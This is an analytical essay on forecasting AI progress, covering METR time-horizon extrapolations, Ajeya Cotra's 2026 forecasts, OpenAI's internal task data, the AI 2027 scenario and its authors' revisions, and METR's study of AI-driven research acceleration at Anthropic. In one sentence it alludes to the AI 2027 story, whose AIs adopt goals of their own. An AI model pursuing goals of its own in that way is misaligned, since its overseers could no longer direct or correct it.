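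The other objection concerned the probabilities. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that a predicted share of votes differs from a probability. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% to say so if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Since the institute scores this question by squared error, 35% is her best answer. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because the share is more likely to be 20% than 85%.

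A panellist with these expectations who answers 23% must believe that rapid progress has only about a 5% chance, while one who gives the same answer but expects the panel to be unanimous and correct must believe that it has a 23% chance. The survey can't distinguish them, so the published figure reveals little about how likely panellists think rapid progress is.

Panellists also may not have answered the question as written. The scenarios ran to three and a half pages with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools because too many people misunderstood it.

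After titotal raised the problem, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the panel's organisers, defended the design on the grounds that people may never agree on whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate forecasts. He argued that asking members to predict the panel's votes also separates a stubborn member's own opinion from what she expects her peers to say. He also said the error had little effect on the report's five main findings because several pieces of evidence supported each one.

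titotal accepted the last point but noted that few of the 18 questions in the first three waves concerned AI progress as a whole, and that readers would be especially likely to quote this one. titotal's proposed fix is to ask panellists for their own probability of each scenario, which nobody can score, and separately for the chance that each will be the panel's most common answer, which the institute can score in 2030.

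## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

The panel forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure that METR, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California, has published since March 2025. METR plots each AI system's horizon against its release date. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the plot the most famous chart in AI. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which forecasters can extend to predict future horizons. But the slope depends on which years they fit, and that choice alone makes reasonable forecasts for the end of 2026 differ by a factor of six.

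### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. People with relevant expertise attempted software and reasoning tasks, some lasting seconds and others many hours, and the length of each task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. AI models then attempted the same tasks. According to METR's announcement of the paper (2025), human time strongly predicted whether a model succeeded, which suggests that models struggle more with long chains of actions than with any single step.

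METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

logit(p) = k × log₂(h/t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes, and k is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and, for illustration, a k of 0.5:

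| Task length for people | 40 min | 80 min | 160 min | 320 min | 640 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 82% | 73% | 62% | 50% | 38% |

Its 50% horizon is about seven times its 80% horizon, which is 47 minutes. This ratio depends only on k. For Anthropic's Mythos, the ratio was about five, with horizons of roughly 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

The last step is to take the models that set records, plot the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fit a straight line:

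log₂ h = a + T/D

T is the release date and D is the doubling time.

The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long they take the AI. A computer must be able to score the results, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. METR itself listed these differences from real work, but Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks they are serious enough to make the benchmark almost useless for judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He also objects that METR based its human times on a very small, biased sample of its peers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work.

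### Published doubling times

METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months, based on models from 2019 to early 2025. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had seen fairly good arguments that a model might reach eight hours by then. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 18 minutes, and he concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

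On 29 January 2026 METR (2026) released a second task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The release gives doubling times for both suites over three periods.

| Models released | First suite | Second suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

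The top row agrees partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. In the other rows the trend got steeper, although METR had mostly re-measured models it had already tested. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made the line steeper because the GPT-4 models are near its start and the other two are near its end. A forecaster's slope can therefore change by a fifth without any new AI system. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

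*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, on TH2, a third and harder task suite. That is longer than the 89-day estimate and shorter than the 131-day one, but the models and tasks differ, so the result is not evidence that progress slowed during 2026.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating the times people took to complete tasks as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less robust. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than they should have been, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

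An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the slope of the trend line, but it does change the date at which the line reaches a given length. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves that date by a bit over four months at the TH2 rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and progress looks slower than it is.

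### From 320 minutes to the end of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at 320 minutes using its second task suite. 31 December 2026 is about 402 days after the release, so if the horizon doubles every D days, the extrapolated horizon on that date is 320 minutes × 2^(402/D).

| Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
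|---|---|---|
| 207 days (close to the original seven months) | 1.9 | 20 hours |
| 122 days (four months) | 3.3 | 52 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 4.5 | 122 hours |

Extrapolating from METR's own figures gives 22 hours for models since 2019 and 45 hours for models since 2023. The method is the same in every case, so the forecast depends on the choice of fitting window. Twenty hours is half a working week, and 122 hours is about three working weeks.

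The starting value is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3, and this uncertainty carries through to every row. With a doubling time of 122 days, for example, the forecast ranges from 28 to 119 hours. The choice of slope matters slightly more than the starting value for this forecast. It matters more still in longer-range forecasts, because the forecasts from different slopes keep diverging while the starting value's uncertainty stays the same factor.

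### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR released the second suite, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record at the time was Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes on the first suite. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, though she expected METR to struggle to measure anything that long.

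She explained her reasoning in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours. She wasn't sure whether the recent trend was faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours.

In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that her forecast already seemed much too low. She now guessed that AI agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

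Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved so many of the long tasks that too few remained to measure its limits well. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra relied more on the tasks behind the estimate. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She also pointed to agents that had written a C compiler or ported a large game, jobs with very precise specifications that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

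Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful for longer tasks. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project can be split, and a project of several years nearly always should be. She compares such projects to a 100-question school test, which is really 100 thirty-second tasks. If this is right, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the parts. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

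### Did one result justify the revision?

The Opus 4.6 result is weak evidence about how quickly task length is doubling. Doubling times of 207, 122 and 89 days would have put the record at about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours when the model was released, and METR's interval contains all three. If errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a measurement of 12 hours is only about twice as likely with a doubling time of 89 days as with one of 207, so someone who had thought the two equally plausible should then have favored 89 days by about two to one.

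The result did raise the level. The random-walk rule would restart the forecast from 12 hours in early February. A doubling time of 207 days then gives 36 hours at the end of the year, and 122 days gives 78. So a forecaster who believed the measurement but kept the old slope had good reason to go from 24 hours to 36. Reaching more than 100 hours takes a doubling time of 108 days or less, so Cotra must also have changed her view of the slope.

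Most of the evidence for a faster trend was available in January. Extrapolating from the first suite's 4 hours 49 minutes at Greenblatt's rate for 2025, by then five months old, gives 38 hours. Using the first suite's rate for models since 2024 gives 62 hours. Measured in doublings, Cotra's median of 24 hours was about a sixth of the way from the long-run forecast of 20 hours to the recent-trend forecast of 62 hours, and the halfway point was 35 hours.

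Her other forecasts that day gave the recent trend more weight. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169, which continues its growth of 15.5 points a year since the 2024 acceleration. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon grows at the same rate, 15 points means three doublings, to about 39 hours, which was nearly her 80th percentile.

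The size of the revision also suggests that her January range was too narrow. A log-normal distribution with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. By March she thought this more likely than not. The probability that a rational forecaster's belief ever rises from p to q is at most p/q, so a rise from 1% to 50% should happen at most one time in 50. However, she never stated her probability for more than 100 hours, and if it was 5% in January, the limit would be one in ten.

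Cotra had decent reasons for caution in January. She had just scored her forecasts for 2025 and found that she had been too high on nearly every benchmark. The recent slope was estimated from few models, and in the earlier backtest on Epoch AI's index, a forecaster who adopted the latest slope in December 2024 overshot. METR's figure of 89 days also appeared between her two forecasts, so part of the evidence for a faster slope wasn't available when she made the first.

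On balance, her January forecast gave too little weight to the recent rate of growth. Her March revision corrected this all at once, after a striking result drew attention to it, and may have gone too far. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, made in autumn 2026 from Anthropic's internal capability index, that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, presumably at 50% success. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 to 20 November gives 18 hours if task length doubles every 207 days, 41 hours if it doubles every 122 days, and 89 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Todd's estimate is also an extrapolation rather than a test result. If it is about right, her January median was too low, and 100 hours by the end of December looks out of reach.

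### Ten milestones

Cotra's January post also listed ten tasks that she was pretty sure AI could not yet do. She put the chance that AI would be able to do them by the end of 2026 at about 80% for five of them and about 20% for the five harder ones. She scored them early, as of 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the results.

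| Field | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's win rate at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not done, on track | Make a film of over ten minutes, close to festival standard | Not done |
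| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or an excellent visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The clearest result was in mathematics, where several systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. Agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples confirmed by formal proof-checking software. Cotra was ready to count the 20% task as done until people told her that agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She decided it was done in spirit, because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

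Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table alone supports a smaller number. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by 31 December, or three by mid-August at a steady pace. She counted two clear successes, one probable and one ambiguous, for a total of three or four. That is consistent with progress anywhere from as fast as she predicted to a third faster, and ten tasks are too few to narrow the range much further.

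Her choice of tasks also limits the conclusions they can support. She had picked milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. She gives this as one reason not to mechanically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the 10% chance that the leading AI company could lose its whole technical staff in 2026 and slow down by less than a quarter. A list of easily specified tasks tends to miss ones like the wedding, which would test reliability and judgment over months of dealing with other people. Agents were nowhere near able to do that.

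### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November report tried to measure judgment directly. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check the choice of a research direction in this way, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Extrapolating from checkable tasks to AI research as a whole therefore assumes that skill at those tasks carries over.

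Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR employees considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

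Models did improve on the first test, however. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were rated "clearly below the bar". Counting only useful designs gives zero for both years, which hides this improvement. But the ratings are a few verbal grades based on researchers' opinions, so forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from them and extrapolate it. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied the limits of AI evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and he welcomed the new tests.

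### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam published a comparison of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the same day as METR's report. Both companies had published how often their AI agents succeed at employees' tasks of different lengths. He estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He finds a gap of more than 100 times for the original AI 2027 scenario, which used this kind of horizon measure in its forecasts.

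Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some failures aren't the model's fault. Researchers sometimes give an agent a vague or impossible task, and its tools can break. Without the adjustment, the horizon would be shorter and the gap larger. METR's task lengths are for a generally skilled programmer, but a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast, so Naam allows for that too. The full tenfold allowance reduces the gaps to about three and four.

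A constant gap would only delay a forecast. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. If horizons on real work are growing more slowly, the benchmark's doubling time is too short for forecasts of AI research.

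OpenAI's data look different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these estimated success rates:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's recent figures but faster than its original estimate of seven months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16.

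The 50% result is more reliable than the 80% result because it lies close to the data. The 80% result extrapolates a curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. If October's second figure were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely change. Two points per month are few to fit a curve to, and Naam had a longer series. Still, his objection is strongest for work that must succeed 80% of the time, and weaker for work that someone can check and retry.

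How often AI succeeds also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The average success rate therefore changes when employees change what they delegate. It will understate progress if they hand over harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit the agents. METR's fixed suite avoids this problem but is less like real work.

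METR's closest answer to this criticism is its own research. It had long said that its tasks differ from real ones, and Naam credits it with trying to close the gap. Earlier in November it also published a study of Anthropic. According to Naam, METR estimated that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. This suggests that AI is useful in real research, but not necessarily that it is reliable, because an agent that often fails may still save time when a researcher supervises it. Naam replies that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. He also complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't check the findings.

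OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. Epoch AI's test on its own work tasks supports this. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that all six models fell short, including the two that lead Epoch's index. But the test gives evidence of real-world ability at only one point in time, not of how fast that ability is rising.

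The disagreement now affects forecasts well beyond software. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to argue against a critic who claimed that extending METR's trend and similar ones implies very short timelines. The chart is a good reason to doubt that a 30-hour horizon on METR's tasks means 30 hours of unsupervised research. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because the success rate of OpenAI's models on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months.

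## AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

A forecaster who extends METR's trend line assumes that AI will keep improving at some past rate. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors forecast that the rate would rise, because AI systems would do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, is the forecaster who entered Steinhardt's contest and helped run the AI Digest survey.

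AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its AI to help with its own research. The AI writes code and runs experiments, so the company finds better training methods sooner and uses them to build a better AI, which speeds up the research again. In the story, AI takes over all of the company's coding around the start of 2027, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, arrives by the end of that year.

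AI 2027 uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI's help. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. It applies only to algorithms, and AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of m raises the overall pace to 0.5 + 0.5m, so with a multiplier of 1.9, AI improves 1.45 times as fast overall.

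The story is faster than its authors' numerical forecasts, which were published with it as appendices. Their model put the median arrival of a "superhuman coder" in December 2028, and Lifland's own median was 2030. The story's details are even less likely than its pace. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the story adopt. AI 2027 therefore describes one scenario at the fast end of what its authors expected, so comparing it with events can show how fast AI is moving but not whether their probabilities were accurate.

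### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each prediction it estimated a pace-of-progress multiplier, which is 1 if progress is as fast as in the scenario, 0.5 if it is half as fast and 2 if it is twice as fast.

For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months. The rise took three times as long as in the scenario, so the multiplier is about 0.33.

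The result depends heavily on the starting value. Like the AI Digest survey, the scenario started SWE-bench Verified from a score that counted the best of five attempts. The record rose 2.5 points from that score by mid-2025 instead of the projected 13, which gives a multiplier of about 0.2. If the starting value is instead the comparable record of 62%, the rise was 12.5 points, nearly as much as projected.

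Progress was running at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace when averaged over categories of prediction, and the group settled on roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers a poor guide to what AI can do.

Revenue ran ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario gives the leading company $55 billion at the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July 2026, so at least one of them was already at $50 billion or more.

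The worst result was for the speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario. A post on the blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the authors' own estimate, this speed-up had reached only 17% of what they predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. One of the authors replied that revenue had since passed the scenario's figures. The 17% was so low because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their old one for the start of the scenario.

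An error in a graph complicates the grade for time horizons. The AI Futures Project had illustrated the scenario with an incorrectly drawn curve of rising 80% horizons. METR's measurements were moving at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, which would put AI well behind schedule. But they were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, which would put AI on time.

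Being on time in February is also weak evidence about the rest of the year, because the curve steepens. It reaches a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. The longest 80% horizon METR has published, from May, is 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings, about one every six weeks.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again in August and found that progress was at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo's central estimate was 75%. Not all of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress, because the group had dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The dropped benchmark predictions included the one for SWE-bench, where the result had been poor. Some predictions for 2026 had failed outright. Public concern had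 not risen, at least in the poll the group had chosen, and the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects.

If AI progress runs at a fixed fraction of the pace in AI 2027, dividing the scenario's time to a milestone by that fraction gives a revised date. In the scenario, coding is fully automated about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until the end of 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until the summer of 2027. The method assumes that progress will follow the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed, including the steep part that nobody has observed yet.

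### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025 the group replaced the appendices with the AI Futures Model. Its inputs are growth in computing power and in research staff, which together with AI labour determine how fast algorithms improve. Better algorithms and more computing power both raise effective compute, the amount of computing power that would have produced an equally capable system with older methods. As effective compute rises, AI can do more coding and develops better research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running. Both in turn speed up research.

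The model's first milestone is the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute this takes, which nobody can measure in advance. The first version based this estimate on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo, for example, assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years.

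Lifland and colleagues set out two problems with that anchor in August. It is unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree about how much successive doublings will speed up, which matters a great deal. Suppose the horizon takes four months to double and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4/0.1 = 40 months in total, so the horizon would pass any threshold within 40 months. If every doubling took four months, each thousandfold increase would take about 40 months.

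In August the group added two more anchors, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If U is the uplift now, V the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and D the time in which U − 1 doubles, then:

time remaining = D × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder and a doubling time of five months, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months. The inputs are disputed. METR's experiments with programmers suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. When asked in April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4.

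| Uplift | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in April 2026 (Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | early 2027 |
| 2 in August 2026 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 in August 2026 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 in August 2026 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The evidence available in August was thus compatible with dates more than three years apart, even assuming the trend would hold. This simplified method is also trend extrapolation. The full model adds the feedback from faster research, but its authors find that the result stays close to an exponential until full automation is near.

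### How the expected dates moved

The authors changed their milestones as well as their dates. The automated coder is a slightly weaker version of the superhuman coder they used in 2025. In November 2026 they emphasised the superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to achieve than either, since a company that had one would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
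|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI around 2027 or 2028 | superhuman coder in 2030 | |
| December 2025 | automated coder in late 2029 | automated coder in the early 2030s | new model |
| April 2026 | automated coder in mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount | faster measured trend |
| August 2026 | automated coder in spring 2028, AI researcher by the end of 2028 | slightly earlier | new anchors |
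| November 2026 | AI researcher in 2027 | AI researcher in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's August date for the automated coder is the one that his median inputs give in the formula above.

The December revision came mainly from changes in modelling. The new model gave dates three to five years later than the old one, mostly because its authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Lifland's date moved much less because he had never fully trusted the old model. He had added more than a year to its December 2028 date in case it contained mistakes, and in August he wrote that he was glad he had. He also moved the new model's dates later for the same reason, but by less.

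The April revision was based mostly on data. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they switched to METR's second task suite and added results for three new models. They also shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

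A rough calculation separates the effects of the last two. If a working year is 2,000 hours, going from April's best 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves another six months. So about three quarters of the change comes from the measured trend and a quarter from Kokotajlo's impression of one model. Part of the faster trend came from a change in measurement, since METR's second suite gave shorter doubling times for many of the same AI systems.

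The August revision came mostly from changes to the model, and their effects nearly cancelled out. The group shifted some weight from time horizons to uplift and revenue. It also began to model the time it takes to train a new system before new algorithms can benefit it, which slows the later stages. The three anchors gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which he took as a reason for more confidence, although all three started from numbers he had chosen.

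The August post also changed the question to when a milestone would arrive if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some authors had already been answering that question and others hadn't thought much about it, so a small part of the differences in the table may come from the change in wording.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of the quantity that drives both the scenario and the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

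METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
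| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the scatter of the scores around the trend, and the choice of method widens it considerably. METR says the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

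METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and said that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The guess relies partly on quick polls of employees, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Users of Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had based an argument on code output instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and he argued that each researcher's output must have more than doubled if the code was of equal quality. Others at METR disagreed with him. Even a large gain per researcher may not speed up progress by the same factor, because researchers must also wait for computing power to run their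 experiments.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

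Mother Jones raised the question of METR's independence. METR depends on companies for access, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed the offer and now requires staff in that position to withdraw.

Private data had been ahead of the public account for some time, so a forecaster with only public data would have been late even with a perfect method. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning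 threshold by mid-July. Including newer internal models raised Anthropic's published estimate of the acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

### What forecasters had expected

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone speeds it up by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Few had expected an acceleration this large so soon. Their most aggressive August forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

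A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress implies that algorithms are improving 2.4 times as fast as before, if they still supply half of progress and computing power grows at the same rate. The authors calculate that this puts actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario they had backed away from during 2025.

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters about a more extreme acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that faster growth in physical computing power was unlikely, and that any such acceleration would most likely come from faster gains from methods applied after a model's main training. Their view on physical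 computing power fits METR's later finding at Anthropic, where METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

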